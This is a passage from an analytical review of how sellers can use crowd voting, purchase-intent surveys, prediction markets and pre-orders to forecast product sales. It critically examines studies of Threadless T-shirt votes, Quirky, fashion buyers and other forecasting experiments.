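But if rivals were marking down the best designs, those designs should have sold well to everybody. For non-voters the elasticity was close to zero, and for outsiders it was negative. The authors reply that sabotage pointed to higher sales and honest dislike to lower ones, and that the two signals cancelled out. That doesn't explain why sabotage would outweigh dislike only among voters, unless the saboteurs were also buying the shirts they had marked down. There were also too few rivals to produce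 most of the low scores. Designers made up at most 8 percent of voters. About 450 designs were open at a time and the average design collected 396 negative votes, so nearly every competitor would have had to vote against it.

Xiao gave a different explanation in the UTS announcement. She said designs that provoke a strong reaction, such as a shirt with a rude image, can be popular even if the reaction is hostile. The estimates for total revenue partly support this. If 50 of the fox's neutral votes had been negative instead, its expected revenue would have been about 11 percent higher. But this is because neutral votes went with lower sales to everybody, while the puzzle is about voters alone. A rude shirt should also attract outsiders who like rude shirts, but outsiders bought less when a design had more negative votes.

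In a check that bears on Xiao's idea, the paper adds the standard deviation of a design's votes, which is high when opinion is divided, to both equations. Among voters its coefficient was −0.98, so designs that divided opinion more sold less to them than their three vote counts implied. But the next table lists the same three coefficients, to the last digit, as the effect of the delay between voting and release, so one of the rows must be a copying error.

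The other estimates suggest that the negative sign on the spread of votes is right. When the researchers added the spread, the voters' elasticity for negative votes rose from 0.57 to 0.80. This is what we would expect if a wide spread goes with lower sales, because negative votes normally widen the spread, and leaving it out would make them look less favourable than they are. The test is weak, though, because the three vote counts already contain most of the information about how divided the voters were.

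A third possibility involves the definition of a voter, which is someone who scored that particular design. If 1,800 members score a design instead of 900, with the same mix of opinions, there are twice as many voters, and their purchases should roughly double even if nobody likes the design any better. The three elasticities would then add up to about 1. For voters they add up to 0.89, compared with 0.21 for non-voters and 0.18 for outsiders. Much of what the equation measures for voters is therefore probably how many there were.

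Negative votes would add to this effect because they were 43 percent of the votes on an average design, so 10 percent more of them makes the group of voters about 4.3 percent larger. Adding 0.43 to the non-voters' elasticity of −0.10 gives 0.33, more than half of the way to the 0.57 that the researchers found. The true contribution must be smaller because negative votes were a smaller share of the votes on printed designs.

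Group size does not explain everything. The same arithmetic predicts an elasticity of about −0.6 for neutral votes among voters, but the actual figure was −1.42. The arithmetic also works only if the extra voters bought shirts at the usual rate, although they had just scored the design 0 or 1. More plausibly, negative votes partly reflect who was voting. Mukherjee and colleagues suggest that voters may be more active on the site, both voting and buying more often. If the most active users also score harshly, a design that happened to reach more of them would collect more low scores and more sales to voters, even if none of the low scorers bought it.

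Two tests could help settle this, but the authors report neither. The first is to replace the voters' revenue with revenue per voter. If the positive link with negative votes disappears, group size was the cause. The second is to remove every vote cast by a designer who had a competing entry open at the time and see whether the link weakens. Until someone runs these tests, group size looks like the best explanation of why voters differed from everyone else, though sabotage may have contributed. Under either explanation, a seller has little reason to count zeros in a design's favour.

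### Months 4 to 24

The researchers also fitted the equation to revenue from the following 21 months, but only for shirts released from 2004 to 2008. The table compares the average elasticities for those five years.

| | Voters | Non-voters | Outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive votes, months 1 to 3 | 1.73 | 1.25 | 1.24 |
| Positive votes, months 4 to 24 | 2.14 | 3.67 | 3.84 |
| Neutral votes, months 1 to 3 | −1.26 | −0.95 | −0.82 |
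| Neutral votes, months 4 to 24 | −2.25 | −4.04 | −4.02 |
| Negative votes, months 1 to 3 | 0.47 | −0.11 | −0.29 |
| Negative votes, months 4 to 24 | 1.18 | 0.63 | 0.45 |

The authors describe the effects of positive and neutral votes as similar in the two periods. The signs are the same, but the later elasticities for non-voters and outsiders are three to five times as large. For negative votes, the later figures are not statistically significant in any year for either group.

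A vote probably doesn't become a better guide to people's tastes as it gets older. With an elasticity of 3.67, the difference in positive votes alone would make the fox design earn more than three times as much from non-voters as the kite design.

Stock is a more likely cause. Walker reported in 2007 that almost every batch sold out, and a sold-out shirt earns nothing more unless staff reprint it. Revenue after the third month therefore depends heavily on which shirts they reprinted. If they mostly reprinted the shirts with the best votes or the best early sales, later revenue would seem to follow the votes very closely. The long-run figures would then reflect the company's decisions as much as its customers' tastes.

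Limited stock could also distort the figures for the first three months. If a popular shirt sold out after five weeks, the size of the batch would have limited its revenue, which would make the elasticities too small. If staff ordered larger first batches of the designs with the best votes, the elasticities would be too large. The researchers had no variable for stock levels, so they could not separate these effects. The paper's breakdown of revenue by year doesn't help, because it repeats the vote counts by mistake.

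### How far the figures apply elsewhere

The authors repeated their analysis without designs that had an average score below 1, then without those above 4, then without those with fewer than 100 votes. They also allowed for the time between voting and release and for how long the designer had been a member. The main results hardly changed. Some of these checks could not have changed them much. Leaving out the designs that scored below 1 gave the same elasticities to two decimal places, presumably because staff had printed almost none of them.

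The researchers did not check the equation against held-out data or compare it with a simpler rule, such as ranking designs by average score or by the number of 5s. The study therefore does not show how large the errors would have been in a real forecast, or whether the three separate counts predict sales better than a simpler rule.

The authors warn against assuming that the results hold for other kinds of product. Threadless shirts are what economists call horizontally differentiated, meaning that buyers choose among them by taste rather than quality. A picture shows nearly everything that makes one shirt more appealing than another. Toasters also differ in how well they work, which voters can't judge from a picture. The authors also note that they studied a single American company, and that people elsewhere may vote and buy differently.

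The data are also old. They end in July 2010, before Threadless changed its rating scale and opened its Artist Shops. In 2010, customers usually could not buy a design from Threadless if it had lost the vote. Today they often can, which may change both how people vote and how well the winning shirts sell.

The elasticities also come from a very narrow range of designs. Riedl and colleagues found that half of the printed designs were in the top 2 percent for their week. The elasticities are most believable for comparisons like the one between the fox and the kite, which both had more positive votes than the average submission. Threadless printed very few designs with only about 40 positive votes, so a sales forecast for one would depend almost entirely on the shape of the equation.

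## Choosing what to ask the voters

Threadless asked its members how much they liked each design. A seller could instead ask voters whether they would buy a design, which of several designs they prefer, how well a design will sell to other people, or whether they will pay for it now. Researchers have compared some of these questions, but most judged the answers against expert opinion, and few had sales figures.

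### Do you like it?

Asking voters how much they like a design measures their own taste. They can answer from a picture with one click, so the seller can collect hundreds of answers per design for very little money. But someone can love a shirt that they would never wear, or would not buy at the price. Voters also use rating scales differently, so one person's 3 may be another's 4. The best evidence that liking goes with sales still comes from Threadless, where shirts with more positive votes earned more.

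The seller also has to choose a rating scale. Riedl, Blohm and colleagues (2010) compared three in *Rating Scales for Collective Intelligence in Innovation Communities*. They asked 313 students and research assistants to judge 24 written ideas for improving SAP's business software. They randomly assigned each person to vote thumbs up or down, give one to five stars, or give separate five-point ratings for novelty, value, feasibility and how fully the proposer had worked out the idea. Seven experts judged the same ideas. The crowd's ranking correlated with the experts' at 0.04 for thumbs, 0.08 for stars and 0.62 for the four-part scale.

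The team concluded that very simple scales give near-random results, and Riedl, Blohm and colleagues again favoured several criteria over one in *The Effect of Rating Scales on Decision Quality and User Attitudes* (2012). But the thumbs and star rankings had a correlation of 0.97. Two separate groups of about 100 people would be very unlikely to produce such similar rankings at random, so the simple scales must have measured something real, which the researchers suggest may have been popularity. The experts had also scored the ideas on the same four qualities as the four-part scale, which made its users more likely to agree with them.

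None of these comparisons involved sales. For a T-shirt seller, popularity is closer to the goal than an expert's view of feasibility, so the experiment is a poor reason to replace one question about liking with four. It does give a reason to avoid thumbs, because people who used them were less satisfied with their own ratings than people who used stars. Thumbs also don't distinguish mild approval from enthusiasm.

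### Would you buy it?

A purchase-intent question asks voters to predict their own behaviour. It costs about as much to ask as a liking question, and it can include the price. "Would you buy this as a T-shirt for $25 in the next month?" makes the voter consider the product, price and timing, which "Do you like it?" leaves out.

People often systematically overstate or understate what they will buy, and their intentions change over time (Sun and Morwitz, *Stated intentions and purchase behavior*). In *Consumers' Purchase Intentions and Their Behavior*, Morwitz reviewed 60 years of research and concluded that purchase intentions predict sales, but imperfectly.

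If voters overstate their intention to buy by the same proportion for every design, the ranking is unaffected. For example, if one in five people who promise to buy a design does so, whatever the design, the seller can learn this from a few releases and divide the number of promises by five to estimate sales. The ranking goes wrong when the share who follow through varies from design to design. A joke shirt, for example, may get many promises and few orders.

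Much of the evidence concerns products that people already know. Armstrong, Kumar and Morwitz (2000) pointed out in *Sales Forecasts for Existing Consumer Products and Services* that earlier studies had measured the accuracy of purchase intentions without comparing them with other forecasting methods. For products that did not yet exist, the most useful result comes from Quirky, a company that made household products from the public's ideas. Purchase intent for the raw ideas helped predict sales.

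### Which of these do you prefer?

A choice question measures relative preference. It avoids differences in how voters use rating scales, since even someone who scores everything 2 has to pick a favourite. However, it needs more organisation, because the 450 designs open for voting on a typical day at Threadless would make 101,025 pairs. The seller can show each design in, say, 40 random pairs, which takes 9,000 answers, and then estimate each design's strength. In the usual model, a design of strength a beats one of strength b with probability a/(a + b), so a design of strength 3 beats one of strength 1 three times in four.

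The winner of a set of weak designs may be something nobody wants, so the seller needs to offer "none of these" as an answer. In sets of three or more, similar designs can split the vote. Two cat shirts may both lose to a fox shirt even though most voters prefer either cat to the fox.

The evidence linking voters' answers to sales is limited. Dahan, Kim and colleagues (2011), in *Securities Trading of Concepts (STOC)*, compared the results of several research methods with the American sales of eight crossover vehicles over the following six years. Two of the methods, people's lists of their three favourites and an online concept test that took account of prices, had correlations with unit sales of between 0.42 and 0.63. With only eight vehicles, a correlation has to exceed about 0.71 to be statistically significant, so these results are encouraging but could be due to chance.

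Sellers can also ask voters which designs to reject. In *Comparing Pineapples with Lilikois*, Banken, Seeber and Maier paid online workers to reject bad ideas for virtual-reality apps from sets of five, and analysed the answers of 66 of them. Workers who saw sets of similar ideas rejected the right ones more often, as judged by a panel of raters, and found the task easier than those who saw random sets. But the similar sets all came from the entertainment category, while the random sets covered every category, so part of the difference may be due to the kind of idea. A seller could still test grouping similar designs cheaply, for example by showing cat designs together.

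### How well will it sell to others?

Sellers can ask voters to predict which designs other people will buy. Unlike a question about the voters' own taste, this one has a right answer that the seller eventually learns for the designs it makes, so the seller can reward accurate voters. Asking for predictions is most useful when the voters differ from the buyers but know them well, as shop staff do, or when there are too few voters to represent the market.

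With hundreds of voters who resemble the buyers, it is usually safer to ask which designs they like themselves than which designs will sell. Their combined answers reflect the real mixture of tastes. Voters who forecast sales may all share a mistaken belief, such as that designs with cats always sell, and adding voters will not correct it. They also tend to assume that others like what they like.

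Bao, Sakamoto and Nickerson (2011), in *Evaluating Design Solutions Using Crowds*, tested a simple forecasting question on 180 ideas for dealing with the oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. One group rated each idea's originality or practicality on a five-point scale. The other group heard that one idea had won an award and guessed whether the idea they saw was the winner. Ten people judged each idea by each method. Forecasting took 15 seconds an answer, compared with 21 for rating, and people chose to do more of it.

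The forecasting question and the ratings agreed moderately, with a correlation of 0.46 for originality and 0.51 for practicality. But about half the ideas received no winning votes and so tied for last place, while the ratings separated the 180 ideas into 47 levels. The researchers recommend the forecasting question for screening out large numbers of poor ideas. That is risky with only ten voters, because an idea that one voter in ten would pick as the winner has a 35 percent chance (0.9 to the power 10) of getting no votes. The researchers compared the methods only with each other, not with sales or expert judgments, and their voters were predicting which ideas would win an award, not which would sell.

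### Betting on the designs

A prediction market is a more elaborate way to collect forecasts. People trade contracts that pay out if a particular event happens, and the price serves as the crowd's estimate of how likely the event is. A preference market works the same way for things nobody will observe soon, such as how good an unmade product is, so the organiser has to settle the contracts by another rule, such as the experts' ranking or the closing price.

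Suppose a contract pays 100 points if the fox shirt is among the season's five best sellers and nothing if it isn't. The price is 40 points, and a trader who thinks the fox has a 60 percent chance buys ten contracts. Many markets use an automated dealer, a program that always offers to trade and adjusts the price by a formula. One version, devised by the economist Robin Hanson, sets the price at

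100 / (1 + e^(−(T − F)/b)),

where T is the number of contracts sold on the fox, F is the number sold against it, and b controls how far each trade moves the price. If b is 100, the ten contracts cost 412 points and push the price up to 42.4. The trader gains 588 points if the fox makes the top five and loses 412 if it doesn't. At a 60 percent chance, the expected gain is 600 − 412, or 188 points. Anyone who thinks the new price is too high can buy contracts against the fox, which pushes it down again.

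Blohm, Riedl and colleagues (2016), in *Rate or Trade?*, compared a betting market with a rating scale. They randomly assigned 120 people, mostly students, to one or the other and gave them two weeks to judge 24 written ideas for SAP software. The raters scored each idea for novelty, value, feasibility and specificity. The traders started with 5,000 points and bet on which ideas would be among the five best. The researchers had no sales figures. They decided which ideas were good by combining the ratings of 11 experts, a one-hour market among four experts, and the rankings of 28 experienced SAP users in discussion groups.

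Individual raters averaged 5.93 and traders 2.31 on a score that rewarded correct classifications and penalised errors. The raters also found their system easier to use and spent about 79 minutes on the site, against 171 for the traders.

The gap almost closed when the researchers pooled each group's answers, as a seller would. Both crowds then scored 11. The raters' pooled ranking had an average error of 65 percent, and the traders' had 75 percent. The researchers report this difference as statistically significant, but they tested it by repeating the comparison with one idea left out each time. Those repeats share almost all their data, so the test makes the evidence look much stronger than 24 ideas can justify. The safer reading is that the market was no better than the ratings and took twice as long.

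Raters were also much better at recognising bad ideas (average score 4.24) than good ones (1.69). Blohm and colleagues therefore advise companies to ask the crowd which ideas to reject when they want a shorter list. They caution that the results may differ for pictures, which people process differently from text.

Dahan and colleagues ran 11 markets, each with 18 to 56 traders and lasting less than an hour, including instructions. In two of them, students traded contracts on eight laptop bags that other students had been able to buy with real money in a simulated shop, so market prices could be compared with sales. When the traders saw the bags as a table of features, prices did not match the purchases. When they saw simple pictures of the same bags, the match was very good. How a seller shows the designs to voters may therefore matter as much as the question it asks.

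The four markets on crossover vehicles all failed to predict actual sales. The researchers attribute this to traders judging the vehicles without regard to price or to what buyers could afford and find at a dealer. The payoff rule may also have contributed. Traders were trying to end with the most valuable portfolio at closing prices, so they could profit by guessing what other traders would pay. In a survey after trading, most said they relied more on what was happening in the market than on their own preferences.

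Of 63 executives and engineers who tried both, 90 percent preferred trading in a market to answering a survey. A market may suit a small, committed group such as a seller's own staff, if the seller pays out contracts according to actual sales and refunds bets on designs it doesn't make. Ratings are simpler when there are hundreds of designs and the voters are casual.

### Eight sweaters

One forecasting test used real shop sales. In *Sales Forecasting, Polls vs Swarms*, Willcox, Rosenberg and Schumann asked young women interested in fashion to rank eight new sweaters by how well they would sell in the 2018 holiday season, and a retailer later supplied the sales figures. Descriptions of the test differ on whether it involved 13 women or three groups of 15. Each woman first ranked the sweaters alone in an online poll. The women then ranked them together using Swarm, a program in which each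 person drags an on-screen magnet to pull a shared puck towards an answer, and can change direction as the puck moves. The three researchers work for Unanimous AI, which makes the program.

| Sweater | Place in sales | Place in the poll | Place in the group session | Share of sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 | 2 | 23.4% |
| B | 2 | 7 | 3 | 21.7% |
| C | 3 | 1 | 1 | 16.8% |
| D | 4 | 2 | 5 | 15.4% |
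| E | 5 | 8 | 6 | 12.0% |
| F | 6 | 5 | 4 | 8.4% |
| G | 7 | 4 | 8 | 1.2% |
| H | 8 | 6 | 7 | 1.1% |

The group session predicted sales better than the poll, and its four favourites sold 24 percent more than the poll's four. The researchers do not report the rank correlation with sales, but it works out at 0.83 for the group session and 0.29 for the poll. A random ordering of eight sweaters would reach 0.83 only about one time in a hundred, so the women probably knew something about what would sell.

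It is much harder to say whether the group session beats a poll in general. With eight products, the margin of error around the poll's 0.29 runs from about −0.5 to 0.8, almost up to the group's score. If the poll had ranked sweater F fourth and G fifth, instead of the reverse, the advantage of the group's four favourites would have shrunk from 24 percent to 10.

The researchers give a p-value of 0.0497 for the 24 percent difference, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. They calculated it by repeatedly drawing new samples of the women's answers while keeping the same eight sweaters. This estimates how much the result might vary with other women, but not with other sweaters, which is what a retailer needs to know for the next season. The group session also came second, after the women had thought about the ranking, and it began with extra questions about how trendy and how widely appealing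 each sweater was. The earlier practice and the extra questions could have helped as much as the software. A convincing test would need dozens of products over several seasons, with some groups using the program first.

### Will you pay now?

With pre-orders and crowdfunding, people pay for a design instead of giving an opinion on it. This removes people who click on a high score for fun, and it makes everyone else consider the price, the wait and the shirts they already own. Each payment is also a sale, so the seller learns the minimum demand instead of guessing what share of voters will buy what they said they would.

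Pre-orders are more work for the seller than a free vote, because the seller has to set a price, take payments, and deliver the product or refund the money. Voters have to pay, so far fewer say yes, which makes the result noisier. If 900 people see a design and 20 percent give it a 4 or 5, the seller has 180 positive votes, give or take about 12, an error of 7 percent. If 2 percent of them pay, the seller has 18 orders, give or take about 4, an error of 23 percent. Getting the error on orders down to 7 percent would take about 11,000 visitors. It therefore makes sense to use a free vote to cut hundreds of designs to perhaps twenty, and then take pre-orders on those.

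Customers who pay early are unusual. They trust the seller, don't mind waiting, and may be friends of the designer. A design with a large following can collect many early orders and then sell little to strangers, so early orders are not a fixed fraction of later sales.

There is little direct evidence on how well early payments forecast later sales. In the laptop-bag experiment, 330 students could spend real money, and Dahan and colleagues used their purchases as the benchmark for judging the market. Nobody then checked whether the same bags led sales in ordinary shops. The case for payments rests mainly on the reasonable idea that buying in advance resembles buying later more than clicking on a number does.

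### Turning the answers into a score

To rank designs, the seller has to reduce each one's ratings to a score. The mean is the most common choice, but it can hide large differences. Here are two invented designs with 1,000 votes each on Threadless's old scale.

| | 5s | 4s | 3s | 2s | 1s | 0s | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moth | 150 | 100 | 150 | 150 | 150 | 300 | 2.05 |
| Boat | 50 | 130 | 220 | 230 | 160 | 210 | 2.05 |

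The two designs have the same mean score, but the moth has three times as many 5s, and the boat has mostly 2s and 3s in their place. The Threadless elasticities imply that the moth would earn about twice as much revenue.

The share of top ratings reflects this. A seller can count only the 5s, which is the strictest measure of enthusiasm, or the 4s and 5s together, which gives 25 percent for the moth and 18 percent for the boat. Both counts leave out most of the votes, so they need more voters than the mean does. With 20 votes each, the moth would average three 5s and the boat one, but the boat would tie or win about one time in five by chance.

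Separate counts of positive, neutral and negative votes keep more information and let the seller weight each kind separately. But the weights have to come from past sales, which a new seller doesn't have, and Threadless's weights may not suit other products. A new seller could start by ranking designs by their share of 4s and 5s while storing the count of each score. After enough releases, it can calculate the mean, this share and a weighted score from these counts and see which best predicts the sales of later designs.

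## Choosing whose votes to count, and how many

After choosing a question, a seller has to decide who should answer it. The voters could be future customers, active members of the seller's community, experts such as its staff, or other designers. Future customers know their own taste, but a seller can't easily find them before they have bought anything. Community members are easy to reach and willing to score hundreds of designs, although the members who scored a given Threadless shirt brought in only about 2 percent of its revenue. Experts have seen earlier designs succeed and fail, but a seller rarely has more than a few experts. Designers look closely at each other's work, but they also compete for the same prize.

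Hundreds of people who each know little can forecast better together than one person who knows a lot, provided they make different mistakes.

### Why many poor forecasts can beat one good one

Suppose a shirt will sell 500 copies, and five people forecast 200, 350, 500, 650 and 900. Their forecasts are off by 200 on average. But the average of the five forecasts is 520, which is off by only 20, because the high and low forecasts largely cancel out.

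Now suppose the shirt has a cat on it, and all five people overestimate how well cat shirts sell. Each forecast is 200 higher, so the average rises to 720 and the crowd is wrong by 220.

The same reasoning shows how much a larger crowd is worth. Say that each person's own error is typically 300 shirts, and that everyone also shares an error, which is typically 80 shirts but differs from design to design. The average forecast of n people is then typically wrong by

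√(80² + 300²/n).

Only the second term shrinks as the crowd grows. The table compares this crowd with one whose shared error is 150.

| People in the crowd | Typical error, shared error of 80 | Typical error, shared error of 150 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 310 | 335 |
| 10 | 124 | 177 |
| 25 | 100 | 162 |
| 100 | 85 | 153 |
| 1,000 | 81 | 150 |

An expert whose forecasts are typically off by 100 is three times as accurate as any one of these people. The first crowd becomes as accurate as the expert at 25 people, and the second never does. Averaging helps experts too, so a seller with four of them should average their forecasts instead of letting the most senior one decide.

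Like overstated purchase intent, an error that voters share spoils the ranking only if it favours some designs for reasons that won't affect sales. Kornish and Jones (2021), in *Raw Ideas in the Fuzzy Front End*, found that people rate product ideas higher with longer descriptions. Wimbauer, Figge and Haeussler (2019), in *Distant Search, but Local Implementation?*, summarise earlier research which found that crowds tend to favour ideas that come with pictures and simple writing. In a T-shirt vote, a polished photograph of a model wearing the shirt could similarly win a design extra votes. The seller can prevent this by showing every design on the same plain shirt, with a description of the same length or none.

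### Consumers and experts at Quirky

Kornish and Ulrich (2014), in *The Importance of the Raw Idea in Innovation*, studied 160 products from the online store of Quirky, a household-products company that received more than 100 ideas a week from its members. They took the words and pictures in which members had first proposed each product and showed them to two panels of people who did not know the products. According to Bettencourt's *Does the Raw Idea in Innovation Really Matter?*, consumers rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to buy each product, without seeing a price, and experts in marketing and product development forecast its unit sales on a scale of 1 to 10.

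Consumers predicted sales better than the experts did. A product whose raw idea scored one standard deviation higher on purchase intent had about 51 percent higher sales, and the link was stronger for products that had been on the market longer. Higher expert ratings were also associated with higher sales revenue, but less closely. The ratings predicted unit sales poorly, although the researchers had asked the experts to forecast units.

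An increase of 51 percent is about 0.41 on the log scale, which is r × σ in the earlier formula. A seller who made only the top tenth of ideas by purchase intent could therefore expect typical sales of about twice the pool's. Bettencourt gives the standard deviation of the consumers' average ratings as 0.0841 points on the five-point scale, which seems too small. About 100 consumers rated each idea, so if individual ratings had a standard deviation of one point, chance alone would give the averages a standard deviation of about 0.1. The researchers may have rescaled the answers to run from 0 to 1. Either way, a seller should not expect an extra 0.08 points on a five-point scale to bring 51 percent more sales.

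Kornish and Ulrich's result does not show that an ordinary consumer judges ideas better than an expert. Kornish told Morwood, an innovation consultant, that only seven experts had judged the ideas and that they had disagreed with each other. A hundred consumers can cancel out far more of their individual errors than seven experts can. Kornish and Ulrich report that as few as 20 consumers gave reliable predictions, which reduces the imbalance but doesn't remove it. Comparing the seven experts with random groups of seven consumers would separate the effect of group size from that of expertise. The distinction matters little for most sellers, since 100 consumers are easier to find than seven experts and may well cost less.

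The study shares some of the weaknesses of the Threadless evidence. The 160 products came from ideas that Quirky had chosen to develop, and the earlier abstract of *The Importance of the Raw Idea in Innovation* lists this selection and errors in measuring quality as complications. The researchers also collected the ratings after Quirky had developed the products, so the ratings were not advance forecasts, although the panels did not know the outcome.

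Kornish and Ulrich also looked at how consumers rated the finished designs. Ratings of the raw ideas predicted ratings of the finished designs better than ratings of the finished designs predicted sales. Consumers therefore seem to judge an early sketch much as they would judge the final product, and most of the uncertainty seems to be about whether they will buy what they rate highly. This helps a seller who wants to hold a vote before paying for development.

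### Customers and professional fashion buyers

Professional retail buyers often decide what to stock at least six months before the season. In *Can crowdsourcing improve prediction accuracy in fashion retail buying?*, Kamran-Disfani and Mantrala (2024) found in an online experiment that a crowd of ordinary customers forecast sales significantly more accurately than these buyers.

An earlier doctoral dissertation from the University of Missouri, *The value of crowdsourcing in apparel and fashion retail buying*, compared forecasts from 60 professional buyers and 397 customers. Across six product categories, the customers' error was 12 to 73 percent lower than the professionals'. If the professionals' forecasts were wrong by 50 percent on average, the customers' would have been wrong by about 14 to 44 percent.

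The dissertation measures error as the mean absolute percentage error (MAPE), the average miss as a percentage of actual sales. A forecast can be too high by any percentage but never too low by more than 100 percent, so MAPE tends to favour cautious forecasters. This may have helped customers' forecasts score better. In *Improving the Crystal Ball* (Kaufman-Scarborough, Morrin and colleagues, 2010), professional buyers rated department-store products as much more likely to sell than consumers did, at 7.60 against 6.24 on a ten-point scale. Less optimism would help a retailer decide how much to order, but not which of two dresses to choose.

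Kaufman-Scarborough and colleagues found no difference in accuracy between professional buyers and consumers. They asked 19 buyers from an American department-store chain and 216 consumers to judge 19 products, priced from $32 to $360, a few days before the products reached the shops. They then followed each product for ten weeks and calculated its profitability as a share of what it would have earned if every unit had sold at full price.

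The most useful question was the highest price a typical customer would pay. The average consumer's answers had a correlation of 0.13 with profitability, and the average professional's had a correlation of 0.16. Answers about how likely a typical customer was to buy the product had correlations of only 0.04 and 0.06. These correlations are weak partly because profitability also depends on how many units the store ordered and how early it cut the price.

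The two sets of findings can both be right because they compare different things. Kaufman-Scarborough and colleagues scored each person's answers separately and then averaged the scores, while the dissertation argues that customers *as a group* forecast better than *individual* professionals. The average forecast of a few hundred customers may beat one professional's forecast even if a single customer's would not. If so, a retailer would also gain by averaging its professionals' forecasts, and the dissertation's comparison overstates what customers know. But the comparison is fair for a retailer that leaves each order to one person.

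### How many voters are enough

In Kamran-Disfani and Mantrala's second study, adding people to the crowd cut its error sharply at first and then by less and less. Mantrala said they found no improvement beyond 100 people, according to the University of Kansas' *Crowdsourcing proves more accurate than retail-buying experts at predicting fashion demand*. The invented crowds in the table above also stop improving much at about 100, but they would level off at a different size if the figures were different. A seller needs more voters when their tastes differ more.

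The number of votes a T-shirt seller needs also depends on how close the designs are. In the earlier example, the fox had 28 percent positive votes and the kite 20 percent, from 900 votes each. With only 20 votes each, the fox would come out ahead about 7 times in 10, and with 100 votes each about 9 times in 10. But even if the fox is known to be more popular, it outsells the kite only about 7 times in 10. Because of these two sources of error, a seller who backs the leader would pick the better-selling shirt 58 percent of the time with 20 votes each and 65 percent with 100, but only 69 percent with 900.

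Choosing the best few designs from a large pool takes more votes, because the top scorers are partly the luckiest. Suppose 450 designs all have a true approval rate of 20 percent. The luckiest would score about 32 percent with 100 votes per design, and about 24 percent with 900. A seller with a limited number of voters can collect about 100 votes on every design, then several hundred more on the leading 20 or 30. The final ranking should use only the second-round votes, because luck inflates the leaders' first-round scores.

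### Who undervalues new ideas?

Researchers have found some support for the complaints that experts reject anything unfamiliar and that crowds reward whatever they have seen before.

Wimbauer and colleagues compared how the crowd and company evaluators judged 869 ideas that the public submitted to a German carmaker's contests in 2010. The crowd's favourites were more novel than the company's. Eight years later, a considerable proportion of the ideas the company had implemented were ones that the crowd had favoured but its own evaluators had not. The researchers argue that employees prefer ideas that fit the company's existing strategy and knowledge, and that formal criteria narrow their view further. However, implemented ideas don't always make money, so the study does not show that the crowd's favourites would have sold better.

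Justin Berg, a professor at Stanford, compared how well different groups predicted the success of circus acts. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Who's the Better Judge of a Good Idea*, he recruited 177 performers who created acts, 120 managers, 42 people who did both jobs, and 150 people from outside the circus. Each of them watched ten videos from a pool of 100 and forecast what percentage of the public would like the act, share the video and go to see the show. Berg then compared the forecasts with the responses of 13,248 members of the public. Each watched one video, rated it on a seven-point scale, and could share it and give the performers part of a small cash bonus.

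Performers forecast the success of other people's acts more accurately than managers and outsiders did. According to INSEAD Knowledge's *Forecasting the Success of Innovations*, managers were no more accurate than outsiders, and on one measure they were less accurate. Lee (2016) reports that managers undervalued novel acts, including some of the public's favourites, although most of the managers had once been performers. Performers, however, overestimated how well their own acts would do.

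Berg thinks that creating ideas keeps people open to unusual ones, whereas judging them against past experience does not. In a lab experiment, he randomly assigned people either to invent products or to write down criteria for judging them. Those who had invented products were more likely to rank the best of four new product ideas first. But Berg had chosen a set in which the best idea was also highly novel. A person who simply liked novelty would have done well, so the experiment can't show whether inventors also overrate novel ideas that are bad.

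Berg asked the outsiders to predict other people's reactions, so their poor forecasts don't show that votes based on people's own tastes would fail. The 13,248 members of the public reported their own reactions, and they liked some very unusual acts. An ordinary person may like a strange design but assume that nobody else will, which is another reason for a seller to ask voters what they like themselves, especially when the designs are unusual. Berg also scored each forecaster separately, as Kaufman-Scarborough and colleagues did, so his results don't show how well the average of the 150 outsiders' forecasts would have done.

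Crowds can also lean towards the familiar when they give their own opinions. In earlier work that Kornish described to Morwood, students' product ideas got higher ratings when other students had proposed similar ones. That may not be a bias, because an idea that occurs to many people may also meet a common need.

Mollick and Nanda (2016), in *Wisdom or Madness?*, compared how a panel of national experts and paying backers on the largest crowdfunding site judged theatre projects. The two groups mostly agreed on which projects deserved money. Where they disagreed, the crowd had usually funded a project that the experts would have turned down. The projects that only the crowd supported did as well as those that both supported.

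This is evidence that the experts were too strict. There is little evidence about plays that the experts loved and the crowd rejected, because the crowd decided which projects got funded on the site. Mollick and Nanda therefore recommend using crowds alongside experts, so that fewer good projects go unfunded. A T-shirt seller could make a small batch of any design that either the voters or the staff strongly favour, and large batches only of designs that both favour.

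The choice of judges also affects what people submit. Deniz and Sørensen (2019), in *Organizational vs. Crowd Selection*, ran two online contests for product ideas and varied what they told participants about the number and identity of the judges. Participants who expected a crowd to judge them submitted more varied ideas. The researchers attribute this to people aiming at a judge's taste when they can picture the judge. More varied ideas are not necessarily better, but in the model by Girotra and his co-authors, a wider spread of quality usually raises the quality of the best idea. A public vote may therefore improve a seller's range slightly, even if staff make all the final choices.

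### Giving more weight to voters with a good record

If some voters are better forecasters than others, a seller could give their votes more weight. Kaufman-Scarborough and colleagues tested this by picking, from their 216 consumers, the 26 whose price estimates had a correlation of more than 0.40 with profitability. Their correlations averaged 0.51, compared with 0.16 for the professionals, and the researchers concluded that a retailer could easily find consumers who predict better than its experts. One of the researchers, Greg Petro, was president of First Insight, a company in this business.

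The researchers chose the 26 using the same 19 products on which they then measured the group's accuracy. With only 19 products, luck moves a person's correlation by about 0.24 either way. If all 216 consumers had the same true correlation of 0.13, about 27 of them would still have passed 0.40 by chance, which is close to the 26 the study found. The researchers warned that a retailer would need to test such a group on other products to rule out chance, and their data give no reason to expect the 26 to do better than the others next time.

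A seller needs long voting records to identify good forecasters. To distinguish a voter whose scores have a true correlation of 0.3 with sales from one whose correlation is 0.1, the seller needs about 100 designs that the voter scored and that later went on sale. Threadless printed about 270 designs a year during the study period, so a member who scored one design in ten would have taken almost four years to reach 100. Counting only a few top voters also loses some of the benefit of averaging.

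Weighting groups of voters is more practical than weighting individuals. For instance, a seller can compare members who bought something in the past year with members who never have. Each group casts thousands of votes, so the seller can soon see which group's share of positive votes tracks sales more closely. The seller should keep the weights only if they predict sales better than equal weights do on held-out data.

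People who have made popular designs are not necessarily good at judging designs. In Berg's study, according to INSEAD Knowledge, performers with a strong history of success were especially bad at assessing acts, probably because they were overconfident. This is a reason not to give past winners extra votes.

### When the voters are not the customers

In Kamran-Disfani and Mantrala's research, crowds that varied more in income and in how often they shopped made especially accurate forecasts. Mantrala told the University of Kansas that people with different viewpoints err in different directions, so their errors tend to cancel out. Varied crowds may also do well because they look more like the store's customers. If the first explanation is right, a seller should recruit as varied a crowd as possible. Under the second, a shop for teenagers should recruit teenagers, because adding older people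 would make the forecast worse. When the vote is about personal taste, it is safer to match the crowd to the customers.

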